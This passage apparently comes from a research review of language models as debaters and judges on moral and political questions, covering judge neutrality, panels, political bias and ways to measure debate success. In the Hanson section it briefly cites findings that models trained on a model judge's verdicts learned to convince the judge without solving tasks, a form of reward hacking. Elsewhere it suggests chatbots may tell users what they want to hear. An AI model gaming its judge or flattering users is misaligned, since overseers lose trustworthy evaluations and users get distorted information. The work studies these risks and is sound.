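Sachdeva and van Nuenen's models gave the same first verdict on 53% to 66% of conflicts when they answered independently. Agreement was probably lowered by the choice of five verdicts and by the researchers' selection of the conflicts that divided Reddit users most. It was probably much higher in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where the models had two options and the questions involved bribes and invented certifications. Carro and colleagues also describe which moral norms the models prioritized in each group of dilemmas, which would be hard if the models had often disagreed.

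None of this shows that sincerity has no effect. It shows that the debates would have come out in favour of sincere debaters anyway.

The consultancy results are also a problem for the claim about lying and refuting. Models that argued their own stance won more often in consultancy too, where no opponent replies, so the advantage doesn't depend on rebuttal. To test the claim, an experiment would have to check whether the advantage grows when an opponent can reply. It would also be unclear what counts as a falsehood on a question with no agreed answer.

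### Separating the two explanations

Researchers can separate the effect of sincerity from that of everything else about a side by using dilemmas on which the models disagree. Suppose models A and B would keep the promise, while C and D would go to the concert. Only the debater defending the promise is sincere when A debates B, and only the one defending the concert is sincere when C debates D. When A debates C, either both are sincere or neither is, so sincerity cancels out. The judge and the dilemma are the same in all these debates, so $m$ and $\ell$ stay the same too.

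If the promise wins 85% of the time in all three kinds of debate, sincerity has no effect. If sincerity multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.5 ($c = 0.4$), the promise should win 89% of the debates between A and B, 85% of the mixed ones and 79% of those between C and D. Carro and colleagues could run this comparison on the debates they already have, if their four models disagreed often enough. The expected differences are small, so the comparison would need many debates.

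Models that would go to the concert may also differ from the others in how they argue, which weakens the comparison. A stronger design would train copies of one model to hold opposite stances, assigned at random. Giving the copies different personas would take fewer resources. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) did this for 131 relationship conflicts, using 500 combinations of age, gender, country, class, politics and personality. Two copies that disagreed about who was to blame argued for up to five turns. Politics and personality had the most influence on their initial positions. However, the personas also changed how the copies argued. For instance, authoritarian personas appealed to authority more and reached agreement less often. A difference in win rate could therefore come from a persona's style of arguing rather than its stance.

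Asking debaters how sure they are of winning would probably not help measure their sincerity. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that ten models, in 60 simulated policy debates per set-up, all began with an average confidence far above 50%, although only one side can win.

Researchers would also ask judges for their own answers before the debate and recruit equal numbers on each side, as Rahman and colleagues did in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. If only the judge's leaning matters, a debater arguing its own stance should win 85% of the time with judges who agree with it and 15% with those who don't, an average of 50%. With the sincerity effect from the example above, the figures would be 89% and 21%, an average of 55%.

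The experiment would need debaters with opposite stances as well as balanced judges, because balanced judges remove $\ell$ but not $m$. With balanced judges alone, a side with the better case could also average 55%.

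## Language models as judges of value-laden debates

Researchers use "judging" for four different tasks: deciding who made the more convincing case, deciding which stance is right, rating the quality of arguments, and predicting which side an audience will favour. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. The model that judged Carro and colleagues' moral debates had to do the first two.

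### Four jobs with one name

Suppose two people debate a fuel tax in a town where almost everyone drives to work. The tax's supporter cites good studies and reasons carefully from them, but never answers the objection that poorer drivers would lose the largest share of their income. The opponent has weaker evidence but answers every objection. The town then votes two to one against the tax.

A teacher marking the speeches for quality might give the supporter the higher grade, while a debating adjudicator might give the opponent the win because of the unanswered objection. Someone could have predicted the vote from the number of cars in town. The town might still have been better off with the tax.

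| Job | What researchers can check the judge's answer against |
|---|---|
| Rating the quality of arguments | Marks from trained raters |
| Predicting which side an audience will favour | The audience's votes |
| Deciding who argued better | Verdicts from experienced adjudicators |
| Deciding which position is right | An answer key, where one exists |

Even when a debate is about a moral question, a prediction of how the audience will vote can be checked against the actual vote. A model could therefore predict the outcomes of moral debates very well without any insight into morality.

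Experiments described earlier show that a judge's different jobs can produce different results. In Carro and colleagues' debates, GPT-5-chat tended to give better marks to the side that usually lost. The persona judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* were more accurate than the people they imitated but often disagreed with those people.

### Agreement with human raters

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of how closely models' rankings of arguments match people's. Models compared arguments two at a time, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Elo formula. They then compared this ranking with a human one. Smaller models gave more stable answers than larger ones but matched people less well, so a model that answers consistently may be repeating the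 same mistake.

Debate speeches are harder to assess than single arguments because a rater has to consider relevance, organisation, style and tone as well as the strength of each point. On more than 600 human-rated speeches, larger models came close to individual human judgments in some respects but differed from people in others.

People disagree about debates too, and it isn't obvious which of the four jobs they are doing when they name a winner. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, where two sides take turns arguing for and against a motion. For each debate, five people who didn't know who the debaters were picked a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 aspects of quality.

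Llama won 256 of 500 individual verdicts (51.2%), and its average score ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. Even if the verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, so Llama could have been slightly better or slightly worse than its opponents. It generally scored higher than people for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality. A judge who scored only presentation would have favoured Llama much more often than these raters did.

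The raters' opinions also tended to shift towards the side they had named as the winner. The better debater may have persuaded them, or they may have come to agree with one side for some other reason and given it the win. Either way, their verdicts reflect both who argued better and which position they found right, and so would the verdicts of a model that learned to reproduce them.

### Neutral answers and decisive verdicts

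Developers often justify replacing human judges with models by citing agreement between the two. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, object that this evidence comes mostly from tasks with definite answers, such as mathematics and coding, or from cases where most people prefer the same response. They instead tested models on questions that divide people.

Their ten datasets contain about 900 questions, each with two possible answers. Some are moral dilemmas, such as whether doctors should carry out a procedure that will paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis. The rest cover political controversies, social customs, matters of taste, unsolved scientific questions, and ambiguous cases of causation or language. When data on people's answers existed, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% of people agreed.

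Five models took on three roles. As answer generators, they picked a side or said the question was debatable. As judges, they read a case of up to 100 words for each side, written by another copy of the same model. They either compared the two cases directly, with a tie allowed, or scored each case separately from 0 to 10, with equal scores counted as neutral. As debaters, two copies argued for three rounds, and a third copy then picked a winner or declared a tie.

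The table gives each model's neutrality rate in each role, averaged over the ten datasets from the paper's detailed results.

| Model | Answering directly | Scoring each case separately | Comparing two cases | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 38% | 0.3% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 29% | 0.4% | 62% |
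| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 13% | 38% |

The models' neutrality fell most on political controversies. On 100 questions from the website ProCon, such as whether a law protecting undocumented immigrants who arrived as children is good for America, the models were neutral 90% to 99% of the time when they answered directly. That dropped to between 11% and 64% when they judged debates, and to between 0.3% and 18% when they compared two cases.

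Radharapu and colleagues suggest that the neutrality people see in a chatbot's answers may be only a facade. They may be right, but the models were answering a different question as judges than as chatbots. Someone can sincerely think that the ethics of eating meat are debatable and also that one of two short essays on the subject is better. The judges were told to assess helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, which mostly means rating the arguments.

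The better evidence for a hidden preference is that the models almost always picked a winner when they compared the two essays, even though the essays were close in quality. When the models scored the essays separately, the winner led by an average of only 1.13 points out of 10. When giving reasons, they tended to favour saving more lives in moral dilemmas, to answer "no" where scientific results were mixed, and to rely on constitutional precedent in American political disputes. They also took sides on matters of taste. For instance, they preferred watching sport on television because it is convenient.

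Every model declared more ties on average after a debate than after comparing two short cases, and the difference was very large for Llama 3.1 8B. Debate therefore doesn't seem to be what makes models take sides. Rebuttals may have exposed weaknesses on both sides, but the two roles also used different prompts, so the debates themselves may not have caused the additional ties.

In the first role, GPT-4o often picked a side when the prompt gave it no explicit neutral option, so the researchers offered one in every role. The high rates in the table's first column therefore describe models that could have answered "debatable".

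### Whether it matters who debated

Radharapu and colleagues also had each model judge debates between copies of the others. A judge's neutrality rate was nearly the same whichever models debated, large or small. They conclude that a judge's stance is probably inherent and that even a persuasive debate won't shift it.

Their figures don't fully support that claim, because they record only how often a judge declared a tie, not which side it chose. A judge could declare ties in 36% of debates regardless of who was arguing and still award the rest to whichever side argued better. The 84.5% repeat rate in Carro and colleagues' moral debates is more direct evidence that judges stick to a side, though it came from a single judge. Researchers could settle the matter by counting how often a judge changes its verdict on the same question when stronger debaters replace weaker ones on only one side.

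Radharapu and colleagues also caution that neutrality isn't always right. Laws on alcohol differ between countries, for example, and a developer may want a model to take a position that fits the local law. People can also disagree about whether a question is open. One item in the benchmark asks whether Adam and Eve were historical figures, and many people would say the evidence has settled it. On a question like that, a model that declares a tie may be wrong, and a falling neutrality rate may be an improvement.

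### Comparing a judge with a divided public

For the moral, causal and linguistic questions, people's answers were on record, so the researchers could compare the models with the actual split of opinion. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Let $P$ be the distribution of people's answers, $Q$ the distribution of the judge's verdicts, and $M$ the average of the two. Then

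$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(P) + H(Q)\big].$$

$H$ is the measure of variation that Carro and colleagues applied to models' repeated answers, calculated here with base-2 logarithms. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap.

Suppose people split 60 to 40 over whether to break a promise, and a judge that decides the case many times splits 95 to 5. The average is 77.5 to 22.5. The three values of $H$ are 0.97 for the people, 0.29 for the judge and 0.77 for the average, so the divergence is

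$$0.77 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.97 + 0.29) = 0.14 \text{ bits}.$$

The judge's verdicts agree with the majority but are far more one-sided than public opinion. Radharapu and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in their models. Judges that compared two cases directly were more decisive than judges that scored each case separately, and their verdicts were further from the distribution of human judgments on all three kinds of question.

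A judge can have a low divergence from public opinion without reading the arguments. The researchers counted a tie as half a win for each side, so a judge that always calls a tie has a 50–50 distribution. If the public splits 60–40, that judge's divergence is only 0.007 bits. A judge that always picks the majority's side has a much higher divergence, 0.24 bits, even though it predicts the winner of every vote.

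The best choice of judge depends on its purpose. If a model is standing in for a jury, its user needs to know how divided the jury would be, so low divergence is useful as long as the judge also distinguishes 60–40 splits from 40–60 ones. Low divergence doesn't help determine which position is right, because the public can be evenly split on a question that has a correct answer.

### Panels and discussions among judges

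One remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several judges. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using 650 general questions on topics such as facts, mathematics and safety. Each question had six answers, and models judged all 15 pairs in both orders. A judge counts as unstable on a pair if reversing the order doesn't exactly reverse its verdict.

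When the six answers came from models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro was unstable on 7% of pairs. When all six came from one capable model, and so were similar in quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro was unstable on 25% of pairs and GPT-5-chat on 44%. A judge of two well-matched debaters also has to compare arguments of similar quality, which is the harder task.

| Judges | Unstable on easier pairs | Unstable on harder pairs |
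|---|---|---|
| Best of three strong models | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Panel of all three | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best of three weaker models | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Panel of all three | 11.6% | 40.0% |

The panels usually helped slightly, but debates among the judges often made the results worse. In these debates, copies of one model took roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist and discussed the answers before deciding. With a small Qwen model, discussion raised instability from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easier pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the harder ones. A larger Qwen model also got worse on the easier pairs.

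On the harder pairs, discussion seemed to help the larger model, which was unstable on 51.8% of them, down from 64.9%. This exception may not be real, because Feng and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that the same model judging alone was unstable on only 41.3% of the harder pairs. Compared with that figure, discussion made the model less stable here too.

The best models appeared more consistent than people, whose judgments were unstable on 14.5% of easier pairs and 33.2% of harder ones. However, Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people but to the same model, so only the human figures include ordinary disagreement between individuals.

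A consistent judge can also be unfair, since one that always sided with the liberal debater would never contradict itself when the order changed. Researchers need questions with known answers to measure whether discussion makes judges more or less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports some results on such questions. Groups of people who had read the same technical debate were right 63% of the time before discussing it and 62% afterwards. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models, with different personas, improved from 58% to 64%.

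Pressure from the majority seems to explain much of this. In panels of three copies that had to agree, judges in the minority switched sides 54% of the time, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Without that requirement, 26% of minority judges who had the right answer gave it up, while 18% of those who had the wrong answer corrected it. In the mixed panels of three, the pattern reversed, with 19% giving up a right answer and 26% correcting a wrong one. A reversal that size could be chance, but it was clearer in panels of seven.

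These judges' beliefs were written into their prompts, and the questions covered topics such as nuclear fusion. On a moral question, nobody could say which minorities had been right to hold out. If the panel is meant to show how opinion divides, a simple count of separate votes preserves information that is lost when discussion brings the minority into agreement with the majority.

Voting has limits of its own. Suppose each of three judges wrongly favours one side in 20% of debates. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be wrong in

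$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 10.4\%$$

of debates. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel is wrong 20% of the time, exactly like a single judge. So a panel helps with political debates only if its members don't share a political leaning.

### Political leanings

Model judges may have shared a bias in at least one test. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three of them score a left-leaning response, a right-leaning response and a balanced one, with positive numbers for the left. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, so the judges placed the balanced response somewhat to the left. They agreed closely about it, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. This was only one balanced response, and it may really have leaned left a little. But if the judges were wrong, averaging their scores wouldn't have corrected the error, and their close agreement would have made the average look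 reliable.

An obvious answer is to choose judges from across the political spectrum, but such a panel is hard to balance when the models' political leanings are uncertain. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, chose its model judges partly for ideological diversity and found conflicting evidence about Grok's leaning. Some tests placed Grok with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

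A model's political leanings on a questionnaire may not carry over to concrete decisions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 75 policy questions to 66 models and found the usual pattern, in which models agreed most with left-wing Swiss politicians and least with right-wing ones. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Their votes were closer to the centre and varied with the language of the question. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A judge with this tendency would favour whichever side opposed a change, and a test for left–right bias would not detect it.

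Models can still show a political lean on concrete questions, such as parliamentary votes. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' predicted votes with real ones in several countries and reports left-leaning or centrist tendencies, along with a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a debate. The researchers rebuilt 5,376 real debates from Debate.org as conversations with a model, and ran nearly 150,000 further conversations with simulated users. Four open models first stated a position on a proposition, then received arguments from one user, or from two on opposite sides, over five turns. The researchers recorded whether the model accepted each user's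 arguments and whether it changed sides.

The models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. Agreement with the users' conclusions can't fully explain this, because the gap remained when left-leaning and right-leaning users defended the same position. For example, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning user because it gives the state too much power. The gap also remained when both users were in the same conversation, so the models weren't simply going along with whoever was speaking.

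Elbouanani and colleagues kept the position the same but varied the argument. A model that accepts the point about workers more readily than the point about state power may be favouring a value rather than a kind of speaker. It could also be responding to better writing, though human annotators checked that the arguments were of comparable quality. Giving the model identical arguments and changing only the description of the speaker would separate the effect of the speaker from the effects of values and writing quality.

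In an experiment on international conflicts, *Poli-Bias* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 score pairs of responses for bias. Hiding the countries' names in some of them barely changed the scores. However, the judges were applying a set of five criteria, which is a narrower task than deciding which side of a conflict is right.

The lean in Elbouanani and colleagues' experiment also depended on training. They trained models further on matching articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, and found that changing the political source material could largely erase the asymmetry or reverse it. A developer could therefore use training data to correct a judge's lean or to push it in a chosen direction.

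### Hanson's proposal for policy debates

The economist Robin Hanson would like language models to judge policy debates in public. In *LLM-judged policy debates*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that conventional wisdom about policy often conflicts with details that specialists know, and that specialists who point this out get accused of political bias. He says models usually repeat the conventional wisdom when asked about a policy, but they also contain most of the conflicting details and can identify the conflict once someone points it out.

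He proposes that two debaters agree on a motion and a model to judge it. All three publish a short opening position, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources, and the model responds with its own analysis and a new position. The model's position after three rounds is the verdict.

This gives the model the hardest of the four jobs, and it works only if the model will change its opening position when the evidence warrants it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's results are discouraging because GPT-4.1 strongly tended to repeat a verdict it had already given. Hanson's judge would state its opening view publicly before reading anything, but it would then read up to 12,000 words of argument with expert sources, whereas the judges in the experiments above mostly saw exchanges of a few hundred words.

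A model that does change its judgment may do so for the wrong reasons. One reader objected that models are too easy to manipulate and that the debates would become a contest of magic phrases. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives this worry some support. When models were trained on the verdicts of a model judge, convincing the judge was often easier than solving the task correctly, although having an opponent reduced the problem. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty for models that decide legal cases, which need to respond to the parties' arguments without favouring the side with the more skilful advocate.

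Hanson also expects people to be slower to accuse a model of bias than to accuse a human expert. Another reader pointed out that people on all sides already accuse models of bias, and that observers cannot inspect how a model reached its verdict. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results support this objection, since warnings of bias made a chatbot less persuasive, and the losing debater would have a strong incentive to give such a warning.

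His most useful suggestion may be an optional one, that everyone first agree on a framework such as economic efficiency and train the model to apply it. Fixed criteria seem to make model judges more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had models write down their criteria for each question before comparing answers, instability fell by 16%. The framework also turns a question of value into something closer to a question of fact, but it can't settle a dispute about the framework itself. A fuel tax might be efficient and still take more from poor drivers than a voter thinks is fair, so an honest verdict would be that the town should have the tax if efficiency is what matters.

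Researchers could test the scheme on motions where specialists largely agree with each other and the public doesn't. They would run each debate twice, once with real expert sources and once with equally fluent invented ones on the same side. If the judge moves from 40 to 65 with the real sources and from 40 to 60 with the invented ones, only 5 of the 25 points are due to the expert knowledge the scheme is meant to add.

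## Measuring success when there is no answer key

Researchers can count how often each side wins a debate about a moral question and how often the judge declares a tie, but neither number shows whether the debate improved the judge's verdict. Other measures might, such as whether the judge still holds the verdict weeks later or whether judges who started on opposite sides come to agree. But a bad procedure can also score well on each of these measures.

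### Irving and Askell's proposal

Before language models debated each other, Irving and Askell (2019) pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers want to use debate where there is no other source of truth, because if there were one, they would train a model on it directly. But without such a source, nobody can check whether a debate produced the right answer.

AI systems couldn't yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters and the judge. Two experts would debate a question in their field, one arguing honestly and the other lying, before a judge who didn't know the answer. Researchers would start with questions with known answers and work up to harder ones about values. The liars would need practice, because beating an unskilled liar is weak evidence that honesty would beat an AI trained to win.

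Their informal trials showed how easily such an experiment can go wrong. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never realised what the judge was thinking. In a later debate, where the judge could ask questions throughout, the judge and several people who read the transcript all identified the honest expert.

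Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge could become fairer if they are willing to correct the bias once somebody points it out, or worse if they welcome arguments that support it. Researchers would therefore have to find or train good judges, perhaps by comparing each judge's verdicts with those of experts or of people who had more time to think. They might eventually be able to select judges without an answer key, but they would need one to test whether their selection method works.

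Irving and Askell suggested that the right answer to a question of value is the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and no biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can observe it, so researchers can only measure things that might correlate with it. Irving and Askell were also unsure that it is well defined for real people.

### Stability and persistence

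Stability is the share of repeats in which a judge gives its most common verdict. If a judge says in 17 of 20 repeats that you should keep your promise, its stability is 85%. Researchers can repeat the same debate, paraphrase it, or stage it again with different debaters. Low stability means chance, wording or the choice of debaters is affecting the verdict. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) argues that a method whose answers change unpredictably can't reliably reveal people's preferences, even if those preferences are stable.

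People are only moderately stable on hard moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them and how many years of life they would gain. Six of the pairs came up repeatedly over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs. So 85% stability is ordinary for a person, and a judge that scored 99% on the same pairs would be more consistent than most people.

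A judge that votes against every proposal without reading the debate would score perfectly on stability, because its verdicts stay the same when the debaters change. The measure also penalises a judge for changing a verdict for a good reason, such as a new debater raising a decisive point. Changing the debaters is a fair test only if both sets make equally strong cases.

Persistence is the share of a debate's effect on opinion that remains after days or weeks. If support for a fuel tax is 6 points higher than in the control group right after a debate and 2 points higher a month later, persistence is 33%. High persistence suggests that people really changed their minds, as in the ten-month follow-up described earlier.

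*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports an experiment with 811 people on US support for Ukraine. One chatbot encouraged participants to take more moderate positions, while a control chatbot confirmed their existing views. Ideological polarisation was about 20 percentage points lower with the first chatbot, and the effect was still there a month later. Some of the difference may be because the control chatbot made people's views more extreme by agreeing with them.

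How long a change of opinion lasts doesn't show whether the argument behind it was good. The effect of a false claim that nobody corrects can last as long as that of a true one, and the effect of a sound argument can fade because people forget the reasons or hear a better argument for the other side.

### Agreement between judges who began apart

Another possible sign of success is that a debate narrows the gap between supporters and opponents of a policy. Researchers measure the difference between the two groups' average opinions before and after the debate. If average support for a fuel tax falls from 75 to 65 among supporters and rises from 25 to 40 among opponents, the gap shrinks from 50 points to 25. This could mean the debate raised considerations that both groups recognise as important.

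*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that people who argued for their own side against an AI softened their position and viewed their opponents more favourably. The conversations reduced polarisation of opinion by 0.43 standard deviations compared with writing an essay without an AI partner. Opinions on three other issues didn't change, so participants seem to have responded to the arguments about the issue they discussed without becoming more moderate in general.

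Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 US adults and found that a chatbot using active listening made people feel warmer towards political opponents and raised their intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that they might be wrong. These changes are welcome, but people can feel warmer towards their opponents without judging the issue any better.

A persuasive consultant could bring opposed judges together by telling them all the same plausible falsehood. The chatbot in the Ukraine experiment was designed to move people towards the middle, so the fall in polarisation shows that it was persuasive but not that the middle was right. If a debate in 1800 had brought slaveholders and abolitionists to agree on a milder form of slavery, this measure would have counted it as a success. And a fair debate can leave people as far apart as before, as in the earlier example of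 the sceptic and the believer.

### Agreement with people who have studied the issue

Researchers can also compare a judge's verdict with the views of people who have spent a long time on the question, such as participants in a deliberative poll. The organisers of these polls survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. Then they survey everyone again.

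*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four American polls of this kind as a standard for the influence of chatbots. In the study, 4,088 people each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals from the polls, and the rest talked about travel. About half of the 65 proposals were on how chatbots should behave, and the others were on subjects such as taxes, energy and voting. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had one said it changed their views.

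For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in opinion after a conversation with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated, both for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01) and for the others (p = 0.02). They found no such correlation among people who had talked about travel.

The chatbots did worse than the polls at bringing people with opposing views closer together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but was practically unchanged (+0.03) after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls but rose by about 0.1 points after the conversations, although the difference from the control group could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

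The two results are compatible. Suppose supporters of a proposal start at 7 and opponents at 3. If deliberation moves the opponents to 4, the average rises by half a point and the gap between the groups narrows from 4 points to 3. If a chatbot moves the supporters to 8 instead, the average rises by the same amount but the gap grows to 5. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than human opponents do, but they didn't test this.

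Participants' ratings of the conversations were a poor guide to how the conversations affected their opinions. They rated GPT-5 lower than most of the other models for qualities such as accuracy and enjoyment, but the six models influenced opinions in much the same way.

A manipulative chatbot could do well on this benchmark if it happened to push people in the same direction as the polls did. It could even push them three times as far without lowering its score, because a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the changes. Hewitt and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which a chatbot gives people better information than the poll did, moves them the other way and scores lower as a result. The polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

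### Understanding the losing case

A judge who has followed a debate should be able to explain the losing side's position. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this ability, called the ideological Turing test. To pass, people have to argue for a view they reject convincingly enough that others think they hold it.

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) tested how well people could imitate their opponents' arguments about veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccines. They asked 600 people to each give three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how much they agreed with each reason, without knowing who had written it. An imitation passed if supporters of the imitated position agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with reasons written by their own side.

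About 54% of the imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. People who passed were less likely to consider their opponents ignorant or immoral. But people who spent more time reading about the issue, or discussing it with opponents, showed no sign of doing better.

The pass rate depends heavily on the pass mark. Non-vegans rated their own side's reasons only 4.49 out of 7 on average. Brand and colleagues rounded this to 4 ("neither agree nor disagree") to set the pass mark, so a vegan's imitation could pass without persuading anybody. When they required agreement or strong agreement instead, the vegans' pass rate fell from 71% to 32%. The researchers also removed insults and rewrote the imitations in the first person, which probably helped some of them pass.

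Many people would pass the Ideological Turing Test before hearing any debate. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports that members of both parties could pass in a study of 1,648 people. To credit a debate with improving judges' understanding, researchers would have to test the judges beforehand or include a control group.

A judge can also pass the test and still be unfair, because being able to state the losing case doesn't show that the judge gave it any weight. Brand and colleagues measured whether people agreed with the reasons, not whether the reasons were good, so a judge who knows an opponent's favourite slogans could do well. Language models would probably pass easily, since they will write a convincing case for almost any position.

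### Knowledge gained about the issue

Even a question with no agreed answer involves facts, and researchers can test whether judges learn them. Knowledge gain measures how much more judges' scores on a factual quiz improve than a control group's. Hewitt and colleagues cite research that found measurable gains from deliberative polls.

Studies of AI-assisted deliberation have used less direct measures. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a visualisation raised participants' ratings of how much they had learned about the topics, but their positions and certainty didn't clearly change. This could be a good result, since people can learn about an issue and still have good reason to keep their view. But participants may also have overestimated how much they learned.

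In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people reflected on a policy before discussing it in a group. More of those who had reflected with an interactive AI said they had looked up outside information. The AI was designed to suggest a search when someone asked it for facts, so the result partly shows that people took the suggestion. The researchers also recorded how far opinions moved during the reflection, during the discussion and overall. Someone who went from 2 to 5 on the seven-point scale during the reflection and back to 2 during the discussion would have moved three points at each stage but zero overall. A large change at either stage therefore doesn't show that people ended up with a different view.

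A judge can learn a lot from a one-sided procedure. Suppose a consultant teaches a judge ten true facts about how a fuel tax reduces traffic and none about what it costs people in villages without buses. The judge will do well on a quiz about traffic but may still reach a badly informed verdict. A better quiz would take half its questions from facts that one side considers important and half from facts that the other side does.

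### The judge's later endorsement

Researchers could return to judges after a few weeks, show them the strongest objections to their verdicts, and measure what share of the verdicts they still endorse. This measure comes closer to reflective equilibrium than persistence does, because judges have to reconsider the question and can't just repeat an opinion they have stopped thinking about.

An experiment by Keswani and colleagues shows why a later judgment isn't always a better one, though they didn't ask people whether they endorsed their earlier choices. Some people considered fewer of the kidney patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired of comparing patients. Other people's answers seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should adapt to changes that come from reflection but not to those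 that come from fatigue. Their data are mostly choices, which don't show why someone changed.

A procedure can also score well on endorsement by making people stubborn. A judge who has defended a verdict in public may stand by it to avoid embarrassment. A manipulative debate could also change the values the judge later uses to assess the verdict, so that the judge sincerely endorses it. The earlier experiment with ChatGPT's trolley advice found that people are poor at noticing such influence.

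### Similar questions that have a key

If a judge is accurate on debates with an answer key, people might trust the same judge on similar debates without one. Irving and Askell considered it essential to find out whether judging skill carries over between subjects. They thought it might, even where expertise doesn't, because recognising a bad argument is different from knowing a subject.

The measure is accuracy on questions with an answer key, and the difficulty is choosing questions similar enough to those without one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required its questions to have a verifiable answer, be accessible enough for laypeople to have some beliefs about them, and resemble the cases for which people would need scalable oversight. Moral questions can meet the last two requirements but not the first, so any set of questions with a key differs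 from them in the most important respect.

A judge could score well on questions of fact by learning to pick the side with the more accurate citations. In a debate about whether a fuel tax is fair to poor drivers, the same habit would lead it to pick whichever side had looked up more figures. A model may also score well on factual questions because it remembers the answers from its training, without having followed the debate.

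Researchers can't fully test whether a judge's skill on factual questions carries over to moral ones, because they would need a way to score the judge's moral answers. Poor scores on factual questions are more informative than good ones, since a judge who falls for false claims about traffic will probably fall for false claims in a debate about fairness too.

### Two judges with the same stability

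Suppose Nadia and Tom both favour a fuel tax, and each judges 20 debates in which the case for the tax is stronger. Nadia follows the stronger argument, while Tom repeats the view he already had. Both vote for the tax 17 times, so each has a stability of 85%.

Most of the other measures could miss the difference. Tom's opinion will last, and he will still endorse it a month later. He may also do well on a factual quiz and state the case against the tax perfectly. Another 20 debates in which the case against the tax is stronger would reveal the difference.

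| Debates | Nadia's votes for the tax | Tom's votes for the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Case for the tax is stronger | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Case against the tax is stronger | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The difference between the two rows measures a judge's responsiveness to argument:

$$R = P(\text{votes for} \mid \text{case for is stronger}) - P(\text{votes for} \mid \text{case against is stronger}).$$

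Nadia's responsiveness is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, and Tom's is zero. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error for Tom's score is about 0.11, so 40 debates are plenty to tell the two apart. Real judges are more likely to be a mixture of the two. A judge who followed the stronger argument 30% of the time and their own view otherwise would vote for the tax in 64% of the second set of debates, which gives a responsiveness of 0.21. Distinguishing that judge from Tom would take about 100 debates of each kind.

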